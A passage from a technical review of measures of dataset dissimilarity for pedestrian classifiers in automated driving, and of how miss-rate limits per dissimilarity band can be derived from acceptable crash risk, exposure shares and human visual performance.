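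Histograms account for gaps in the training data, because a value that never occurred in training falls in an empty bin even if it lies between two common ones. Training images unlike any in the test set do not raise the score, so a night-only test set scores low if the training data include plenty of similar night images.

The score can miss unusual combinations because it treats each component separately, and principal component analysis removes only linear relationships between activations. An image can therefore have a common value on every component even if the network never saw that combination in training, as might happen with heavy rain in darkness.

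Incorvaia and colleagues tested four variants, labelled PM0 to PM3, on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They rotated the images, blurred them, changed their brightness and added noise. PM1, the variant mentioned earlier that failed on rotation, also scored only 0.43 for blur and −0.06 for brightness in one set of trials.

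The other three variants did much better, with most coefficients above 0.9. But only one of the ten combinations of variant and trial set reached the pass mark of 0.95 suggested earlier for all four degradations. Several failures were narrow. With six strengths of degradation, a single pair of neighbouring values in the wrong order lowers the coefficient to 0.94, a figure that appears repeatedly in the results.

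They then used dissimilarity to predict each network's performance. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predictions, where 0.1 corresponds to 10 percentage points of accuracy. LeNet-5 is a small early network, used here with two types of neuron (tanh and ReLU), and ResNet-18 is deeper and more modern.

| Variant | LeNet-5 (tanh) | LeNet-5 (ReLU) | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM0 | 0.132 | 0.056 | not reported |
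| PM2 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| PM3 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.099 |

An error of 5 points would be small enough to help decide which road images to label first. An error of 10 to 13 points is too large for setting limits, because a fair limit on the miss rate might be 8% in one band and 22% in another. The errors for ResNet-18 are more relevant because ResNet-18 is closer to the networks in cars. PM2 was the best variant for one network and the worse of two for another, so these results don't identify a variant that a standard could adopt.

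### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Two other measures compare features, the numbers that a network extracts from an image. The features can come from a network unrelated to the classifier under test, so these measures suit the fixed feature network proposed earlier.

The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features. For a reference dataset R and a test set T, its square is

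FD² = |μ_R − μ_T|² + tr(Σ_R + Σ_T − 2(Σ_R Σ_T)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

The distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the datasets otherwise differ. For example, a feature might equal −1 for every day image and +1 for every night image in a reference dataset with equal numbers of both, giving it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test set of dusk images whose values form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would be at distance zero, although most of its values lie between −1 and +1, where the reference dataset has no images. A test set of only night images would be at a distance of about 1.4, even though half the reference images are night images.

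Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. Inception, the network most researchers use for this purpose, produces 2,048 features, so the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), a study of medical images, reports that distances of this kind can be highly unstable when sample sizes change. Their scale also varied noticeably between medical datasets, so a value of 40 might be large for one and ordinary for another. The study proposes a normalised score, which was close to 1 for the out-of-distribution test set in three of four datasets. The score is therefore useful for flagging unfamiliar data, but it can't sort such data into bands if it is always close to 1.

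Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) keeps the individual images. It uses a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for two images with similar features and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(r, t),

where r and r′ are different reference images, and t and t′ are different test images. If the datasets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the datasets as within them, and the terms cancel on average. With a suitable kernel, MMD would detect the gap in the dusk example. It would also put the night-only test set far from the reference, because it is symmetric.

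The computation this measure requires grows with the number of image pairs. A reference dataset of 200,000 images has 20 billion pairs, though the maker needs to compute the term for those pairs only once, and approximations require much less computation. The choice of kernel matters more than the amount of computation. With a narrow kernel, nearly all images count as unrelated, while a wide one obscures real differences, so a standard would have to specify the kernel width as well as the feature network.

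*Evaluating the robustness of ML models to out-of-distribution data through similarity analysis* provides some evidence that both distances predict performance. It expresses the Fréchet distance and a form of MMD relative to a baseline of familiar data, which reduces the problem of scale. Larger relative distances tended to accompany larger drops in a detector's average precision on unseen data, but this correlation doesn't establish that a fog set and a night set at the same distance cause the same drop.

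### Learning the relationship from altered datasets

A distance becomes a prediction only when someone has worked out what accuracy goes with each value. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, proposed doing this with artificial datasets, in an approach they called AutoEval:

1. Take a labelled seed set with the same distribution as the training data.
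2. Transform it in many ways to make many new sample sets, all of which keep their labels.
3. For each sample set, compute a description of its features, such as their mean, and measure the classifier's accuracy.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the description.
5. Apply the regression to a new, unlabelled dataset.

Most of the effort goes into creating and classifying the sample sets, because the seed set already supplies the labels. Deng and Zheng reported promising predictions for real test datasets, which is better evidence than a correlation on altered images alone.

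The regression learns only from the transformations that its makers chose. Darkening daylight photographs produces dark pedestrians, but not the headlight glare or grain of real night images, and no simple transformation turns a German street into an Indian one. The regression is also specific to one classifier, so a software update would require a new regression. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) addresses this second problem with meta-learning, in which a system learns from many past evaluations how to evaluate a new model. The system takes as input descriptions of the shift between the new model's training data and the unlabelled data, and can adapt using a small set of reference results, if available.

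For a requirement, AutoEval is more useful for calibrating a measure than as the measure itself. A standards committee could apply it to many reference classifiers and check whether fog, darkness and blur reduce accuracy equally at the same distance.

### Classifier two-sample tests

The discriminator described earlier, a second network that tries to tell two datasets apart, is the basis of the classifier two-sample test:

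1. Take equal numbers of images from the reference dataset and the test set, and mark which is which.
2. Train the discriminator on some of them.
3. Measure its accuracy a on the rest.
4. Compute D = 2(a − ½).

D is 0 when the discriminator is only guessing and 1 when it separates the data perfectly. With the best possible discriminator, D equals the total variation distance. Apart from sampling error, any real discriminator gives a lower D, so the test tends to underestimate the distance.

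In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi applied the test to recordings from autonomous vehicles on public roads. They used the road layout and the recorded positions and speeds of road users, but no camera images. An encoder network condensed each 10 to 15 second recording into 64 numbers. Training the encoder took about two weeks on one H100, a data-centre processor. The discriminator was a small three-layer network.

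The driving software was the same in every comparison. The discriminator was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in one region (D = 0.067) and 66.5% of the time for different regions in the same week (D = 0.330). Under the bands from the pedestrian example, the change of week would stay in the strict band and the change of region would fall in the middle one, which seems sensible.

The link to performance was much weaker. Between the two weeks, the share of recordings with an uncomfortable driving event fell from 0.0624 to 0.0608, a difference of 0.0016, while D was about forty times that difference. Other cross-week comparisons found more U-turns in one period, more large vehicles cutting in during another, and temporary roadworks. A discriminator can use any of these differences, but they need not change how often the ride is uncomfortable. Lu and colleagues conclude that a detectable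 shift need not change every performance metric equally. The figures measure driving comfort rather than a miss rate, so they are not direct evidence about perception, but the same reasoning applies to a camera. A discriminator can easily separate summer from winter by the leaves on the trees, which may matter little for recognising pedestrians.

The choice of discriminator also affected D. Across six types, the accuracy between regions averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, or about 0.06 in D. Two laboratories would have to use the same type and settings to agree on D within 0.01.

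Small test sets also make D less precise. Its 95% margin of error is about ±0.03 with 4,000 held-back examples but about ±0.09 with 500, which is nearly half the width of the strict band. A discriminator trained on too little data is also less accurate on weak shifts.

Some users of these tests report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the distributions were the same. A p-value is a poor substitute for a distance. In an artificial example, a small local shift and a large general one both had a p-value of 0.012, because the calculation could not resolve smaller values. The discriminator's accuracy clearly distinguished them, at 53.1% for the small shift and 64.9% for the large one.

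### The Data Representativeness Criterion

A discriminator can tell camera images of unlit roads from those of sunny streets so easily that D would be close to 1, and the same goes for dense fog or a new camera. Once the discriminator is always right, D can't increase any further, however much worse the classifier becomes. This problem was largely absent from those recordings.

Schat, van de Schoot and colleagues (2020), in *The data representativeness criterion*, encountered this limit with brain scans. They simulated scans of 20 brains as seven different scanners would record them. They trained a network to classify brain tissue in small patches from scanner 1, then tested it on patches from the others. They also used a discriminator to compare the scanners and calculated the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e), where e is the discriminator's error rate. This is twice the D of the two-sample test,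 so it ranges from 0 to 2.

The table gives the tissue classifier's error rate on each new scanner. The classifier was trained on 105,000 patches from scanner 1 and only 500 from the new one.

| New scanner | Difference from scanner 1 | Tissue error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | very small change of settings | 5.8% |
| 3 | larger change | 5.8% |
| 4 | larger again | 12.3% |
| 5 | largest change of the same setting | 29.7% |
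| 6 | very different settings | 84.3% |
| 7 | weaker magnet | 46.1% |

For scanners 2 to 5, the distance grew with the change of settings, and the error broadly grew with it. For scanners 6 and 7, both distances were close to the maximum of 2, but one error rate was nearly twice the other. The measure therefore fails the condition that equal distances should mean similar performance, and it does so for large shifts, where reliability matters most for a safety requirement.

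Schat and colleagues wanted a threshold that would separate acceptable shifts from unacceptable ones. Their Data Representativeness Criterion (DRC) uses the discriminator's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. For similar datasets these probabilities cluster around 0.5, and for different ones they spread towards 0 and 1. The method fits a beta distribution π, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the probabilities. It then compares π with two benchmarks:

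DRC = KL(π ‖ b₁) / KL(π ‖ b₂).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate another. Benchmark b₁, which has a narrow peak at 0.5, represents similar datasets, and benchmark b₂, which is flat, represents dissimilar ones. A ratio below 1 means that the training data are representative of the new data. Beyond training the discriminator, the method requires only a short calculation.

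The result depends heavily on the benchmark b₁. Suppose the probabilities follow the fairly broad distribution Beta(10, 10). The DRC is 0.38 with Beta(25, 25) as the benchmark, so the training data count as representative, but it is 4.3 with the narrower Beta(100, 100), so they don't. In the experiment, changing the benchmark also moved scanners 3 and 4 across the threshold. Schat and colleagues treat the benchmark as a way for users to choose how strict to be, and they suggest suitable benchmarks based on the tissue errors. But that requires labelled data, and it means that they used the same experiment to set the threshold and to show that it worked.

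The DRC has two further defects as a measure for dissimilarity bands. It could not be computed for scanners 6 and 7, because the curve fit fails when the datasets are fully separable. It also doesn't always fall as datasets become more alike. If the discriminator can hardly tell two datasets apart and its probabilities follow the very narrow Beta(1000, 1000), the DRC against Beta(25, 25) is 0.44, which is higher than for the less similar pair above. Both values are below 1, so the DRC classifies both pairs correctly but ranks them in the wrong order. It can therefore give a rough warning but can't be used as a scale of dissimilarity.

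### Statistical distances on driving images

Simpler distances work directly on pixel values or other measured quantities. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) compares the colour histograms of driving images, which record how many pixels have each intensity of red, green and blue. It uses three standard formulas: histogram intersection, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance. It treats intensity shifts of up to 40 levels in either direction as "safe", meaning the driving network should still be reliable, and converts that range into limits on each distance.

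This resembles a dissimilarity band and takes very little computation. But a histogram does not record where the pixels are, so rearranging an image's pixels at random would make the pedestrians unrecognisable without changing any of the three results.

In *Identifying Underrepresented Driving Scenarios in Training Datasets with SafeML Robustness Monitoring*, Bergler, Tavakoli-Kolagari and Lundqvist (2024) compared six statistical distances on eight datasets from the driving simulator CARLA. The Wasserstein, Kuiper, Anderson–Darling, Chernoff, DTS and Cramér–von Mises distances all compare distributions of numbers. The datasets covered similar routes under different conditions, including normal lighting, impaired lighting and a failure of the street lamps. They wanted to know whether a small decline in conditions would measurably increase the distances. They report that normalising the distances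 allows precise comparisons and meaningful thresholds.

These thresholds separate driving conditions. They are not limits on accuracy, because the reported result covers distances between datasets rather than a classifier's errors. A simulator would be a good place to measure those errors, since it has the position of every pedestrian and can supply free labels.

Image measures have predicted the errors of driving systems poorly in studies that compared the two. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined networks that make simulated images look more realistic, and tested whether image-quality metrics track the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system. Some correlations were below 0.10, and some had the wrong sign, with better image scores accompanying larger errors. The systems' own confidence was no better a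 guide, since one network reduced the vehicle detector's prediction errors but none brought confidence closer to its value on real images.

### Estimating accuracy from the classifier's outputs

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 estimates accuracy directly from unlabelled data, without computing a distance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the main methods, of which importance weighting is the easiest to follow. If a classifier recognises 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, and half the pedestrians in a new batch appear at night, raising the weight of the labelled night results to half gives an estimate of 77.5%. The method assumes that the correct label for a given input has not changed. It also needs some labelled night images, because without them there are no night results to weight.

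Lu and colleagues tested a local version of this method, which changes the weights only where the discriminator finds a difference. When they used one day of driving to estimate the rate of uncomfortable events on the next, the adjustment reduced the error from 4.21% of the true rate to 0.63%. This was a favourable case because consecutive days share most of their conditions.

Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence, which is often too high. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence separately for each class. This matters for pedestrians because a single correction for all classes would mostly fit cars, which are far more numerous. Their tool, MOVAL, can also estimate metrics other than accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that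 a shift amplifies a classifier's biases, so its outputs alone don't reliably indicate its performance. The paper's method combines these outputs with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and measures how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. Its estimates were consistently better than those of earlier methods across several datasets and architectures.

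Detectors are harder to assess in this way than classifiers. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) estimates a detector's performance from its predictions. When the detector produces no prediction for a pedestrian, there is little to examine, and miss rate measures how often this error occurs.

The study closest to vehicle sensing is *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Its better method, POT, compares the radar detector's outputs with label frequencies in the training data. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true value, even as the detector's predicted labels drifted. With that margin, POT could still estimate an 18% error rate for a detector whose true rate is 8%. Because POT relies on the training frequencies, a real change in the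 surroundings, such as many more pedestrians outside a school, might also raise its estimate when the detector is working as well as before.

None of these estimates can serve as D, because a classifier predicted to perform worse would then get a looser limit. They are more useful for choosing which images to label.

### Comparing the families

The table shows whether each family of measures meets the earlier conditions. "Likely" means that the property follows from how the measure works but has not been convincingly tested on images. The entries in the Fréchet distance and MMD columns apply when the features come from a fixed, published network.

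| Condition | Neuron ranges | Anomaly scores | Fréchet distance | MMD | Two-sample classifier | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero for matching samples | likely | after rescaling | not for small samples | likely | yes | no |
| Rises with degradation | no | mostly | likely | likely | until it saturates | no |
| Same performance at the same value | no | not shown | not shown | not shown | no | no |
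| Needs no labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only once the benchmark is fixed |
| Stable with 500 to 1,000 images | likely | likely | no | likely | no | not shown |
| Reproducible by an assessor | with the same network | with the same network | yes | with a fixed kernel | with a fixed discriminator | with a fixed discriminator and benchmark |
| Hard to game | no | not shown | not shown | not shown | no | no |

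The requirement depends most on the third condition, which no family of measures has passed. Neuron ranges and the DRC look unsuitable for setting limits. The two-sample classifier detects change well, but it saturates on large shifts, and a date stamp can produce a misleading result.

Anomaly scores computed from the features of a fixed network are probably the most promising option, although none of these studies tested that combination against miss rates. It would keep the one-way comparison and avoid giving a looser limit to a network whose activations are easily disturbed. Large pretrained vision models could supply the features. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses them to detect changed conditions and new kinds of object, without reference to the driving network. MMD on the same features would be a reasonable second choice.

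The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only partly apply to driving. The calculations work on images of any size. Failures probably carry over better than successes, since a measure that rates a photograph of a bird as more familiar when it is darkened is unlikely to do well on an unlit road. The prediction errors of 5 to 13 points do not carry over, because the images and the task are too different.

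One difference is the size of the object. A digit fills most of an MNIST image, whereas a pedestrian 48 m from a typical high-definition camera might be 70 pixels tall and 25 wide, less than 0.1% of the picture. A distance computed from whole images would therefore mostly reflect road, sky and buildings. Cropping the images around the pedestrians would help, but that requires either a person to locate them, which amounts to labelling the data, or a detector, which leaves out the pedestrians it misses.

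Researchers also usually degrade the small images in one way at a time and evenly across the picture, while real shifts come in combinations and affect some parts of a scene more than others. For example, fog hides distant pedestrians more than near ones, and headlights leave part of a night scene bright.

Testing this directly would take little extra work, because Mahin and colleagues already have results from five detectors, all trained on clear daylight images, for detecting people in fog, rain, snow and at night. Computing each candidate measure on those images would show whether conditions at the same distance on a given measure have similar miss rates.

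## Setting the performance bound from acceptable risk

A dissimilarity measure sorts test sets into bands. The limit on how many pedestrians a classifier may miss in each band should come from the risk that the public will accept from the whole car. Engineers find this step difficult. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners whose challenges included breaking requirements down and quantifying quality. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) state the general principle that hazard analysis should set a bound on perceptual uncertainty for each driving situation, tight enough to keep the crash risk reasonable. A performance-dissimilarity requirement applies this principle to dissimilarity bands.

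### From an injury rate to a failure probability

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW did this for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They find ISO 21448 vague on how to break a vehicle-level criterion down to components, and note that ISO/PAS 8800 is written on the assumption that this has already been done.

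Their criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that the system must cause injuries less often than human drivers do, by a chosen safety factor. They divide the permitted injury rate among hazardous scenarios. For a brief scenario, such as a vehicle blocking part of the lane, the rate is a product of four terms:

injury rate = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λ is how often the scenario occurs, p_b is the probability that the car reacts wrongly, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes the injury in question.

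In one illustrative example, a partly blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the car does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the acceptable risk from this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, then the probability of failure per encounter, p_b, can be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in two million encounters. No single camera is likely to achieve that, so the example uses three channels (camera, lidar and radar), and the car brakes when any two detect the obstacle. If each channel fails independently with probability p, at least two fail with a probability of about 3p². Each channel can therefore fail about once in 2,450 encounters without exceeding the bound.

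Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, calculates how reliable a single sensor would have to be without this redundancy. He starts from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of human driving and assumes 10 safety-critical decisions per hour in good conditions and 100 in difficult ones. To match that death rate, the sensor could miss a person in at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of decisions in good conditions and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in difficult ones. His calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every miss as fatal, but it shows that a miss-rate limit of several per cent is defensible only if the rest of the car catches nearly all the misses.

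### Scenarios, misperceptions and conditions

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide the step from the vehicle to the classifier. They first identify a hazardous scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, and then the pattern of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash is the product of three terms:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misperception | scenario) × P(crash | scenario, misperception).

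The middle term depends on the classifier. They split it by "perception-only" conditions, which make errors more likely without changing how the car has to drive:

P(misperception | scenario) = Σⱼ P(misperception | scenario, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario).

Dissimilarity bands can replace these conditions. The conditions must together cover every case without overlapping, which is hard to arrange with names such as "crowded" and "backlit" but automatic with bands.

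The case study concerns a lidar detector that must keep track of a stopped car ahead while its own car travels at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and a crash becomes unavoidable if braking then stops for about five more frames. The study therefore classes 14 or more misses in an approach of up to 55 frames as hazardous.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
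|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on a hazardous misperception | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The weighted sum is about 10⁻⁴ per approach, and crowded scenes contribute 89% of it, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in those scenes. Their share is high because they had only 67 test frames, which makes the upper bound much looser. A manufacturer in this position should collect more test data before trying to improve the network.

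The allowed crash rate is also high in absolute terms. Salay and colleagues assume intersections 500 m apart with a stopped car at each. At 40 km/h, a vehicle makes 80 approaches per hour, and the bound allows one crash in about 125 hours. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but a manufacturer would need either a better detector or a less pessimistic analysis.

### Missed images and missed pedestrians

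A car receives many images of the same pedestrian, so a miss in one image is rarely dangerous. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out the limit per image for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs during taxiing. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses seven or more. With a miss probability p per image, the probability of failure is

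Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

This equals the safety objective when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. With a network that misses a tenth of all images, the system then has a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000.

The calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and that it never misses the others. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the objective. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by the reflective surface of the car ahead, which persist throughout the approach.

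If the pedestrian classifier misses a person in a dark coat on an unlit road in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next. Testers should therefore count missed encounters, judging each one on the whole sequence of images before the car must brake. This removes the need to assume that errors in successive images are independent, but it requires test data with image sequences instead of single images.

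### The exposure calculation for pedestrians

The figures in this example are illustrative. The hazardous scenario is a pedestrian crossing ahead of the car.

1. The manufacturer allows 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour in this scenario from failures to detect the pedestrian.
2. The car has to brake for a crossing pedestrian once in ten hours, and half of these encounters would end in a collision if it did not. It may therefore fail to brake in at most 10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters.
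3. The car brakes if either the camera or the radar detects the pedestrian. The radar misses 0.2% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, so the camera may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.002 = 1%.

The manufacturer must divide this 1% among the three dissimilarity bands. If eᵢ is the share of pedestrian encounters in band i and mᵢ is the miss-rate limit there, the overall miss rate is at most e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + e₃m₃.

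| Dissimilarity d | Miss-rate limit | Expected share of encounters | Contribution | Share after a change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 70% | 0.35% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 25% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.73% | 100% | 1.35% |

With the expected shares, the car stays within its 1% limit. With the changed shares, it can exceed that limit by a third, even though the classifier still meets its own limit in every band. A dark winter or sales in a country with few street lamps could cause such a change. If the middle band keeps its 9%, the third band can grow from 1% to only about 3.8% of encounters before the car exceeds its limit. The shares must be of pedestrians met, not hours driven, because people walk at different times from when car traffic is busiest.

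A flat limit of 1% in every band would hold for any mix of conditions. But it would let the classifier miss twice as many pedestrians by day, when better performance is easy, and a camera might not be able to meet it on unlit roads. A bound that varies with d makes better use of what the classifier can do, provided the manufacturer has estimated exposure correctly.

Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Someone who walks home along an unlit road every night could face a miss rate 20 times that of someone who walks by day, and the rest of the car has to compensate for that difference.

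The radar must also detect pedestrians that the camera misses. Suppose that, of those pedestrians, the radar misses 2% in the third band and 0.2% in the others. With the expected shares, the probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian rises from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, above the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁵. Heavy rain could have this effect if it degrades both sensors. The manufacturer should therefore measure the radar's performance separately in each band, using the pedestrians that the camera missed.

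The calculation needs to be repeated for other hazardous scenarios, and the strictest resulting limit applies in each band. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, illustrate why one scenario is not enough. They added noise and other disturbances to the camera images used by a model that plans the car's path. When the average path error was allowed to grow by 15%, the model tolerated noise up to a strength of 50 overall. For individual manoeuvres, the limit ranged from 30 to 70, the strongest noise tested, although the 30 comes from only seven recordings.

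Stopping at signals tolerated noise of 70 and lane keeping only 50, but when a disturbance changed the model's stated reasoning, 11.8% of the path deviations at signals were in the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. These results concern planning and don't give a miss rate for a classifier, but they suggest that the scenario that tolerates the most degradation may also have the worst failures, so a risk calculation should include severity.

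### Steps, lines and cut-offs

The three bands make g a step function, which is easy to test and needs only enough evidence to show that the bands differ in difficulty. However, the permitted miss rate jumps at each boundary. The classifier is allowed to miss 2% of pedestrians at d = 0.49 and 10% at d = 0.51. Two laboratories that calculate D slightly differently could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and a manufacturer gains a great deal by shifting a test set just above a boundary.

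A straight line removes the jumps but fits this risk budget badly. If the permitted miss rate rises evenly from 0.5% at d = 0 to 10% at d = 0.8, it is already 1.7% in the middle of the first band, where 90% of encounters occur. Taking the middle of each band as typical, the overall miss rate could reach 2.0%. A curve that multiplies the limit by the same factor for each step in d works better:

1 − g(d) = 0.5% × 20^(d/0.8).

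The curve has the same end points, but the overall miss rate is at most about 0.9% on the same assumption. An error of 0.01 in d changes the limit by only 4%. However, the curve sets a different limit for every value of d, and none of the measures examined so far is known to be that precise, so steps are the better choice until a measure is known to be precise enough.

The simplest bound is a floor with a cut-off, where the system must meet one minimum performance up to a certain dissimilarity and must not operate beyond it. BMW's example system has such a cut-off for one named condition, rain, in which it does not activate. Changes in exposure do not affect the floor, and the classifier protects pedestrians equally in all permitted conditions. However, the cut-off makes the system available less often.

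A cut-off can also tighten the acceptance criterion because, as Werling and colleagues point out, human drivers may have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain. If a manufacturer excludes rainy nights, it has to compare its system with human drivers in easier conditions, and the permitted injury rate falls. The manufacturer should recalculate the budget after each change to the ODD.

### Anchoring the limit in human vision

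The risk calculation depends on several uncertain estimates, such as how often pedestrians cross and how often the radar fails. A standard could instead require the classifier to keep working for as long as people can see the object. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) notes that this approach assumes society treats the perception of a mature, unimpaired person as good enough for driving.

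Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) first proposed the approach in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. After they added noise that people could not see to a street image, the detector YOLO v4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had previously missed. Both changes, including the improvement, indicated instability.

The full method followed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022). It measures the visual change between an original image and an altered copy as

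Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The change counts as zero if people can't see it or if it improves the image. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers sorted the altered images by Δ and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. Up to that point, the classifier's accuracy must not fall either. A second requirement is that its answers stay as consistent as they are under the slightest alterations, which testers can check without labels.

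None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% under noise. The accuracy of another network, which classified small, low-resolution images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

In the terms used here, this is a flat bound with a cut-off at the limit of human vision. It is easy to justify to the public, and the manufacturer's training data do not affect it. But it has four weaknesses as a replacement for limits based on risk:

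- It limits only the loss of accuracy. In one of the paper's own examples, a classifier satisfies the accuracy requirement by being right on a third of the images both before and after the change. A minimum performance on the originals is needed as well.
- It requires an undamaged original of every test image. That is possible for artificial frost, but a photograph taken at night has no daylight copy with the same people in the same places.
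- The cut-off depends on the kind of change and on the images. People began to fail at 0.48 for altered colours and at 0.98 for blur. For frost, the figure was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the low-resolution ones. Even for human eyes, equal values of Δ don't mean equal difficulty.
- A glance of a fifth of a second at a still image is not much like driving. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, also warn that human bias can distort the interpretation of such comparisons.

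Drivers can slow down when they can't see well in fog, so driving doesn't necessarily become unsafe at the point where human vision fails. Human vision is more useful as a check on the bands. If people recognise pedestrians as reliably in light rain as in dry weather, a manufacturer should have to explain why its classifier needs a looser limit in light rain.

### The reward for narrow training data

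Even when the limits come from acceptable risk, measuring dissimilarity from each manufacturer's own training data rewards narrow data. Suppose two manufacturers sell cars for the same ODD, in which 5% of pedestrian encounters occur in fog. Manufacturer A trained its classifier on plenty of foggy images, and manufacturer B trained its classifier on none. Both classifiers miss 0.4% of pedestrians in clear conditions.

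| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity of the fog test set from its own training data | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Miss-rate limit in fog | 0.5% | 10% |
| Actual miss rate in fog | 1% | 8% |
| Result | fails | passes |

B's classifier passes even though it misses eight times as many pedestrians in fog as A's. A could also pass by discarding its foggy images and retraining, as long as the new classifier missed no more than 10%. Or it could pass with its existing network by leaving those images out of the reference dataset it declares, unless an assessor checked the training records.

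One remedy is to require a minimum performance over the whole ODD. Applying the requirement to the average achieves little here. Because fog is rare, A misses only 0.43% of all pedestrians and B 0.78%, so both meet the 1% limit. If the requirement applies to every cell of the ODD, say a miss rate of at most 5%, B fails as it should. But A still fails the band limit, so a company that collects foggy images still faces a stricter test than one that does not. Limiting the miss rate to 0.5% in every cell would treat them equally, but then the bands would have no purpose.

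A common reference dataset removes the incentive. If the fog test set lies 0.4 from a dataset published with the standard, both manufacturers face a limit of 2%, so A passes and B fails. Collecting more training data can only help a manufacturer, because it may improve the classifier and can't change the limit. Companies with the same ODD would also have the same share of encounters in each band, so an authority could publish those shares for everyone to use.

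A drawback of this remedy is that whoever compiles the common dataset decides which conditions get looser limits. With a one-way measure, night driving would fall in the strict band if the dataset included many images of unlit roads, and in a loose band if it left them out. The dataset should probably contain only ordinary daylight driving, so that d measures departure from easy conditions.

A second difficulty is that each manufacturer's camera produces different images, so even a sunny test set could be far from the common dataset. Testers could avoid this by mounting a standard reference camera beside the production camera. They would calculate d from the reference camera's images and the miss rate from the production camera's. This would also prevent a manufacturer from raising d by altering its own camera's images.

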